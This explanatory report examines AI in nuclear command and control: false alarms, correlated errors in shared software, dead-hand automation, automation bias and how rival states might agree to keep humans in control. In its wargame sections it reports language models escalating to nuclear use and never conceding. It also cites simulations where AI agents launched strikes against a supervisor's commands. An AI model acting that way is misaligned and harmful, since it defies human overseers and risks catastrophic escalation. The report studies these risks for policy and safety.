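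Losing contact with a radar base or headquarters can be as alarming as receiving a false message, because an attack would cut its communications. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska lost contact with NORAD and with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland at the same time. The links were supposed to be separate, so it seemed very unlikely that both had failed by accident, and bomber crews prepared to take off. But the lines all ran through one telephone relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

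AI that defends a network could produce the same coincidence. If it had authority to isolate any headquarters that seemed to be under cyberattack, it might mistake the surge of messages in a crisis for an intrusion and cut off several headquarters within seconds. To everyone else, that would look like the start of a war. Scharre and Depp do not report that any software has this authority today.

Many of the sensors and communication links used for nuclear command also serve conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, help to defend troops and allies against conventional missiles. In a war over Taiwan, China might disable one to weaken those defences, and Washington could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Autonomous weapons would make this kind of mistake more likely. A drone hunting for radars could destroy one that belongs to the nuclear warning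 system, even though nobody had chosen to attack it. Kimball fears that attacks on nuclear infrastructure could prompt nuclear retaliation, and writes that India carried out such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not automatically lead to nuclear retaliation.

Sharing also lets errors in conventional systems spread to nuclear ones. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into it or could. In 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces presented closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities as a benefit of advanced AI. That integration might well help commanders, but it would also give errors more ways to spread between conventional and nuclear systems.

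### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. A declassified *Memorandum for the President* told President Carter that the system had worked as designed when it automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

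When warning screens showed an attack, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Doubts grew after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The screens were showing a realistic simulation. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system.

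On 3 June 1980 the main American warning centres again received notice of a large attack, and B-52 crews started their engines. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* recounts that the cause was a failed chip, which also produced alarms on 28 May and 6 June. NORAD's computers tested their communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The number of missiles on the screens kept changing and differed between centres, and the sensors had detected nothing.

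During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. phone call reporting that a Soviet attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists dates the call to June 1980, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places it in November 1979. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then sent Carter a memo. According to Time's summary, published after the memo's release, Brown expected the automated parts of the system to produce misleading warnings occasionally, but saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information. Repairs took years. GAO recommended or reviewed better message formats and error checks in 1981, and GAO (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers.

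On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He later explained that a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. Ground radars also detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes Petrov as the person most people have in mind when they want a human in the loop.

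On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway with instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar crews could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and no missiles followed it. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering anything.

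In all four cases, people checked the alarm against something the faulty equipment had not produced, such as another sensor, the rocket's later course, or their own idea of how a war would begin. AI could have helped with some of these alarms. Software that looks for failing equipment would probably have noticed the jumping numbers of 1980, and a filter trained on reflections from clouds might have prevented the alarm of 1983.

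The 1979 alarm would have been much harder for an AI classifier to identify as false. Software that learns to recognise a nuclear attack has to train largely on simulations, and the false data in 1979 were a simulation. A modern classifier that received them might have reported an attack with high confidence. Like the officers, it would have needed to know that the satellites had detected no launch to correct the mistake.

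### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack after an alarm. It combines how reliable the detector is with how likely an attack was beforehand, the prior:

P(attack | alarm) = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))

Here D is the share of real attacks that the detector catches, F is how often it gives an alarm when there is no attack, and p is the prior. Take one hour as the unit. A detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one quiet hour out of 10,000, or about once in 14 months. In peacetime the chance that an attack begins in a given hour is, say, one in a million:

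0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

After an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 1%. This surprises most people, because the detector seems almost perfect. But false alarms are about a hundred times more frequent than real attacks, so nearly every alarm is false. In a severe crisis, with a prior of one in a thousand, the same alarm means something very different:

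0.99 × 0.001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.91

If a second detector, such as a radar, has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

| What the staff see | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One detector gives an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| One gives an alarm and the other is silent | 0.01% | 9% |
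| Two independent detectors give an alarm | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| Two displays show an attack, but one AI drives both and errs once in 10,000 hours | 1% | 91% |

The second row is roughly what happened in 1979. Even in a crisis, a probable attack becomes a probable false alarm if radar detects no missiles. The lack of a detection is weaker evidence if the enemy could have disabled the radar first, which is one reason a cyberattack on warning systems would be so dangerous.

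The last row shows the case where the same AI processes both sets of data before anyone sees them. An error in that AI can put the same false attack on both displays, so their agreement adds almost no evidence that the attack is real. Even if the shared software erred much more rarely, in only one hour out of a million, two alarms in peacetime would indicate a real attack about 49% of the time instead of 99%.

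Fusion can still be worthwhile, because software that uses both sets of data may detect more attacks and make fewer mistakes than software that uses one. But the warning staff need at least one source that has not passed through the software, such as a radar crew who can look at their own screen and answer a telephone. The numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real priors, but the effect of shared errors does not depend on the exact figures. It also occurred in the 1961 relay station failure, which involved no AI.

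### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

Some strategists accept these risks and still want more automation, because they fear that an attack might kill the leader or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. An enemy who expected that might be tempted to strike first.

Soviet leaders had this fear in the early 1980s. Their engineers considered a fully automatic system for retaliation, but the one they put into service in 1985, Perimeter, kept people in it. According to later accounts by Soviet officers and by the journalist David Hoffman, it worked in this order:

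1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff.
4. If there had been explosions and contact was gone, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers went ahead, they launched command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio the launch order to the surviving missiles.

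The Soviet Perimeter system automated the conclusion that the leadership was dead, but left the launch to the officers in the bunker. It is uncertain how much freedom they had. They would have been cut off from everyone, with standing instructions and a machine's signal that the conditions for launch had been met. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning looked doubtful. However, Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it can hardly have deterred Washington. A Russian general said in 2011 that it was still in service.

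In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in a War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. They wanted an AI-based system to do all three, following responses chosen in advance, so that an enemy could no longer hope to escape retaliation by striking quickly. In a sense a person would still have decided, since the president would have approved the responses.

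This proposal goes further than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions. A system meant to beat a short warning time would have to act on the warning itself. With the detector in the Bayes example, it would launch by mistake about every 14 months. A real system would use several sensors and stricter conditions, but its designers could never test it against a real attack, and no one like Petrov would be there to judge a five-missile attack implausible. A response chosen in advance also cannot account for events the president did not foresee, such as a stray test missile or an unauthorized launch by a rebel officer.

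Critics also dispute the need for speed. The United States keeps submarines at sea that an enemy cannot easily find, and they can retaliate hours or days after an attack. A president who relies on them does not have to launch during the few minutes of warning. Advocates of automation can reply that submarines still need a valid order, and that AI may one day make them easier to find. More durable radio links and clear rules on who takes over if the president dies would address the first problem without letting software begin retaliation. If submarines did become easy to find, the pressure to launch early would grow, and so would the harm from acting on a false alarm.

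The Pentagon did not take up the idea. Shanahan, who ran its AI centre at the time and was enthusiastic about almost every other use of AI, publicly ruled out using it for nuclear command and control. The argument for a slow system like Perimeter, which acts only after nuclear explosions, is stronger than the argument for one that acts on warning. But even a slow system hands over the decision when information is worst, and a rival who knows about it has to worry that it might malfunction.

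### The AI upstream of the decision

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own. But a president would still comply fully with the Lima statement if they spent six minutes looking at an AI-written summary of AI-filtered data, picked one of several AI-drafted options and gave the order.

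Shanahan (2026) argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions, and may have little to do with authority over the weapons. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 is similarly broad, addressing AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications.

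Under Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends heavily on the prior, which is how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. Leaders form their prior from intelligence reports, news and diplomatic messages, much of which may pass through AI long before any alarm. If a false report convinces them that the enemy is preparing for war, a routine sensor error a day later can look like confirmation. This can happen even if neither AI system controls a weapon, and the warning staff may not know that the report and the alarm both depended on AI. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

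An incident in 2026 resembles the first half of this sequence. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing a CNN story, reports that American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship after intelligence indicated that it carried components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air, according to Keating. One of CNN's sources said that the intelligence report had "almost started a war".

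CNN based the story on four anonymous sources and did not explain how the analyst used the chatbot or how anyone discovered the error. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible but goes beyond what is known. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. The incident can support either side of the argument. People made every decision and still nearly boarded the ship, but they also caught the mistake, and they had more than ten minutes to do it.

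A pledge about the launch decision has value, although critics are right that it leaves most of these risks in place. A launch is the one step that nobody can undo, and a person who must approve it can at least check whether another sensor shows the same attack. The pledge also rules out a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Extending it to every system that feeds into the decision would be difficult because the boundary is hard to draw. It might cover a weather model, a translation program or the software that removes false missile tracks, so a total ban could increase the number of false alarms.

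More limited measures would address particular failures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, regular independent studies of how nuclear weapons might be detonated or launched by accident or without authority. It warns that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, which may not be true of AI. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. States could also require that one warning channel reach the leader's conference without passing through the shared software, which would preserve the independent check that exposed the 1979 false alarm.

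Kimball's most far-reaching suggestion, which does not concern AI, is that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A leader who intends to wait until missiles have landed can avoid launching on a false alarm, whether a chip, a cloud or a language model caused it. Waiting means accepting that some of the country's own missiles and bombers might be destroyed on the ground, which the American and Russian armed forces have long been unwilling to do.

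## How people and AI models decide in simulated crises

Both red lines assume that a person would sometimes decide differently from a machine, and that the person who must approve a strike or a launch would use their own judgement. Human approval would add nothing but delay if people always reached the same decision as the machine, or if they accepted whatever the software proposed.

Researchers cannot test how people and AI models decide in a real nuclear crisis, so they rely on simulations. They compare the two by putting large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, into wargames, where players act as governments and choose how to respond to a crisis. They also study how people treat a machine's advice by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often the volunteers follow it.

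### Early wargames with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of the same model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each country chose from 27 actions, from messages and trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. They scored every action by severity, from −2 for a step towards peace to 28 for a violent attack and 60 for nuclear use.

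All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. The countries built up their armed forces in every scenario, although they could have disarmed. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score jumped by more than 50% in a single day, with no predictable pattern.

Nuclear strikes were rare in all but one model. In the calm scenario they made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none in any scenario. They made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It justified one strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The other models' lower rates therefore seem to be due largely to that training, which Rivera and colleagues warn is fairly easy to undo.

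That experiment had no human players, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and gave them a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Many small Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, and by the second of two rounds an American AI weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of advisers in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

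GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were not more aggressive in every respect. In the first round they were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often when the president's priorities in the briefing were to protect American lives and the carrier group and to avoid escalation.

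The models also deliberated differently from the experts, who argued with one another. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, and this "farcical harmony" persisted even when the researchers told the model to stage a real discussion. The simulations therefore largely lacked the objections from colleagues that can stop a bad decision. Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome.

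### Three models in nuclear crises

The models in those two studies are well out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could run up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline.

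Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and the more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression. A side won the game if it built a large enough lead.

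At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis reached threats of strategic strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland. The table shows how far each model escalated. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% is one appearance.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached full nuclear war |
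|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minor one to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, had noticed the same tendency. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she told Politico, as Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reported.

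Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against the other two models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a large tactical nuclear campaign on the 19th. GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious if it had been tested only in open-ended crises. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

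The rules of the game explain some of these results. To imitate accidents, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe. It never substituted a milder one. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents and notes that they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. Only Gemini chose to start a full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 started the two accidental ones after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and the tactical campaign in the other, so the 14% in the table does not reflect any decision to start one.

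The scoring may also explain why no model made a concession. A model that backed down lost territory, and although both sides' forces wore down under the rules, deaths were not counted. A player who cared only about winning therefore had good reason to escalate. Real leaders also fear losing, but they would have to live in a country hit by the other side's missiles.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Language models learn from published texts, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They discuss their doubts in private, so the public record used to train models contains the threats but few of the doubts. Panda and Reddie think the games show how models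 behave but reveal little about how people would fight a nuclear war. Evidence about model behavior is still useful for the red lines, which concern what might happen if a model advised or replaced those people.

### A larger test with less escalation

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software for the US government. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises between states. In each crisis, a model advised a named country and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question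 five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was in both this test and Payne's games, so the difference in results cannot be due only to newer models being more restrained.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while the figure of 95% counts whole games. An average game lasted about 16 turns, in which the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

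1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

A rate that looks negligible in a single answer would therefore produce nuclear use in nearly half the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games' deadlines and scoring, and from an opponent who was also escalating.

The benchmark also showed that the models' answers are unstable. All five runs of the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42%. An officer who asked once would see a recommendation with a confident rationale and would not know that another run might have contradicted it. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

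Small changes to the question also changed the models' answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

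A single multiple-choice question resembles how a staff officer might consult a chatbot, while a long game is closer to how a crisis unfolds. But researchers wrote all these scenarios and decided which options existed. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of crisis questions, the models did so 19% of the time, mostly to combine options or attach conditions. All the models were general-purpose products. No public experiment has tested a military system with its own instructions, secret documents and extra training, which might be more or less restrained.

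### People also escalate

People might not do any better than the models. In the Taiwan Strait game, 94% of the expert teams that acted aggressively in the first round did so again in the second. Even among expert teams that first took de-escalatory steps, 65% turned aggressive after the AI weapon misfired. The figures were 99% and 73% for GPT-4 and 100% and 86% for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the difference between the experts and GPT-4 is within the margin of error.

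History does not settle the question either. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that leaders feel a strong inhibition that the models in the 2026 games lacked. Payne suggests that fear may be part of the reason, since Kennedy and Khrushchev were plainly afraid in 1962. But Payne points out that the record is short and that the inhibition might break in a worse crisis than any so far. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American military wargames, where replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use.

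The first assumption therefore holds only in part. People and models decide differently, but nobody has shown that people are reliably calmer. No published experiment has put current models and serving officials through the same simulated nuclear crisis.

Human approval can be worthwhile even if people are no calmer than AI models on average. If a strike needs both the software's recommendation and a person's consent, a mistaken strike goes ahead only when both make the mistake. This works as long as their mistakes have different causes. Copies of one model share tendencies, so a second copy is a much weaker check than a person.

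The same reasoning supports using AI as a check on human decisions. The LessWrong post suggests letting AI systems object to a human decision to escalate, or even veto it, without giving them any power to start or escalate a conflict themselves. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would permit this. Governments would probably resist a veto, because a malfunction could block a genuine order to retaliate. Software that only advised against a launch would not raise that problem.

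### Who trusts the machine too much

The second assumption is about the person who approves. Automation bias would make that person accept bad advice from a machine. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right, and it can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew overrode the system and shot the plane down.

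For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI over-trusted it the most. Those with almost no experience of it leaned slightly towards distrust, and over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most.

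In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| Result | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences such as age and skill | 8.3% | 18.2% |
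| Scored as rejecting the AI's correct answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They also considered how well the adviser had been tested, which the public hardly did. In the study, both groups ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

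That count probably overstates distrust. The cadets' figure comes from 516 rounds, about the total number of easy rounds they would have played with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues also caution that some people may have been confident in their first answer.

It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training. They were already better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, hardly better than guessing. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. And they were students answering a classroom survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with no lives at stake. The paper recommends similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers, who may behave differently.

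Real approvers may make more errors than the estimated 8.3%, because people in the experiment had two advantages that real approvers may lack. They committed to an answer before hearing the AI's, and in the easy rounds they could see everything they needed to check the AI's answer. An officer in a headquarters often sees the software's recommendation first and may have no other picture of the target. The experiment also did not measure how often people fail to act because the AI has raised no alarm.

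Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen the software get a thousand targets right has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### What an approver needs

Approval takes time, and armies buy these systems largely to save time. Using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, a unit of 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the recent war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Some of the time saved had been wasted, but people had used some of it to check the work. An officer who has to approve 80 targets in an eight-hour shift has six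 minutes for each, with no breaks. To keep approval meaningful, a state could limit how many targets one person may approve per hour. Such a rule would not give a president more time to respond to a missile warning, because the missile's flight time sets that limit.

The approver also needs something to check the software against, as Petrov had in 1983. An army could provide this by copying the experiment and having the officer record a judgement from the raw image or radar track before seeing the machine's. The research that Kahn and colleagues review suggests that such independent checks work best, while an explanation from the software can increase misplaced trust if it is too simple or too hard to follow. Asking a language model the same question several times is an easy way to expose an unstable answer, but it will not reveal a mistake that the model repeats each time.

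Training should teach people when a system fails as well as how to operate it. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests including wrong recommendations in exercises so crews get used to catching them. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't show which part of a West Point education helped, if any did. The Patriot crews of 2003 show what can happen without such preparation. Training also achieves little if official procedure requires staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, a danger Kahn and colleagues distinguish from automation bias.

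Finally, the approver must be able to refuse. None of these experiments tested this, because participants faced no consequences for refusing. In a war, an officer who blocks a strike may have to explain why a launcher escaped, while one who approves a bad strike can blame the software. Commanders can reduce the pressure to approve by recording refusals and treating them as routine. The record would also help them spot officers who may have stopped checking, such as one who has approved a thousand recommendations in a row.

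*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Telling a model to wait for permission is therefore not enough. The weapon also needs a separate lock that only a person can open, so that refusing permission stops the weapon.

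## Why rivals might accept the same limits

A government can require human approval for its own weapons without consulting anyone. To want a shared limit, it must also care whether its rival complies and be willing to comply itself when breaking the limit would bring an advantage.

### The argument for common ground

If a Chinese drone sinks an American destroyer by mistake, the United States loses the ship, but both countries face the war that might follow. Each therefore has an interest in the other's weapons working properly and in a person being able to stop them. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published by Breaking Defense, Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS call for the United States to pursue superiority in military AI, but they also write that such accidents benefit nobody. China raised the same concern in a 2021 position paper,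 quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, which warned of strategic miscalculation and "escalation of conflicts".

However, governments sometimes want a rival to fear an accident. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, helped develop the idea that both nuclear superpowers gain from a stable balance in which neither is tempted to strike first. But Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, writes that Schelling also sent President Kennedy a memo during the Berlin crisis of 1961 recommending that any use of nuclear weapons serve "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The purpose was to make Moscow fear a general war enough to back down. A leader who thought this way might find an automated force useful because the enemy could not count on anyone to call it off, although the leader could not count on that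 either.

Rivals might also accept these limits because their leaders want to make such decisions themselves. A president or party chief who has spent a career gaining control of the armed forces has little reason to let software start a war. In China the Communist Party insists on its command of the army, and Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns AI in general. Fear of being killed could also make a leader more willing to automate. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, mentions the American and Israeli strikes that devastated Iran's top leadership within hours. A leader who expected a similar attack might want retaliation arranged in advance, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter, although even they left the launch to officers in a bunker.

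Finally, both countries would give up little by accepting the limits. They could still use AI for intelligence, planning, logistics and missile defence. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that the two could agree on ways to prevent accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said after the Shenzhen meeting that the limit had nothing to do with competition, according to Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026). This is more plausible for limits on nuclear launch than for limits on drones that hunt for missile launchers.

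### A two-player table

A simple game shows how much the choice depends on the payoffs. The United States and China each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or automate the decision, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell lists the American payoff first, then the Chinese one.

| | China keeps approval | China automates |
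|---|---|---|
| **US keeps approval** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US automates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides do best when both keep approval. If only one side automates, it gains speed but might start a war by accident, so it gets 3. The side that keeps approval is slower and exposed to its opponent's errors, so it gets 0.

The best American choice depends on p, the probability that China keeps approval, as Washington estimates it:

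Keep approval: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Automate: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Keeping approval is better when 4p is greater than 2p + 1, or when p is above 50%. At 60%, approval is worth 2.4 and automation 2.2. At 40%, approval is worth 1.6 and automation 1.8.

Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Jervis (1978) used it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain how states that want the same outcome can fail to reach it. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but each may chase a rabbit for fear that another will. A hunter who voices this fear makes matters worse, because the others then expect him to leave. Similarly, an American official who warns that China is about to automate its forces could lead Beijing to expect the United States to automate its own.

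Changing one payoff can change the result. If automating alone brings 5 instead of 3, automation is worth 4p + 1, which is always 1 more than approval. Washington then does better by automating, even if it is certain that China will keep approval. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides automate and get 1 each, although both could have had 4. If automating alone still brings 3 but keeping approval alone brings 2 instead of 0, approval is worth 2p + 2 and automation 2p + 1. Washington then does better by keeping approval, whatever China does.

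| Automating alone | Keeping approval alone | When restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | If the rival is more than 50% likely to keep approval |
| 5 | 0 | Never |
| 3 | 2 | Always |

Fear of a rival's accidents gives a state a reason to want an agreement, but not a reason to keep its own side of it. A mistaken Chinese attack harms the United States whether or not American weapons are automated, so greater fear of one would lower both American payoffs in the right-hand column by the same amount and leave the 50% threshold unchanged. The United States would keep its side because it feared its own accidents, wanted to stay in control or lost little by waiting for approval.

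Fear of the rival's accidents matters more if the game repeats, because one side's restraint can then preserve the other's. Suppose automating alone brings 5, and each side keeps approval until the other automates, then automates for good. A side that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in every later one. If w is the chance that each round leads to another, the expected loss is 3w ÷ (1 − w), which exceeds the gain of 1 once w is above 25%. Restraint can therefore survive even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as each side would notice the other cheating. Cheating is hard to notice when it involves software, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about the race to superintelligence, points out that inspecting for one weapon may reveal others. War also weakens the incentive, because leaders who think they are about to lose everything may not care about later rounds.

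Planners do rank outcomes this way, and sometimes leave one out. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and recommended that Britain build. It left out the case in which neither did. A defence ministry would make the same mistake if it compared only having autonomous weapons with facing them without any of its own.

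### Which payoffs fit each red line

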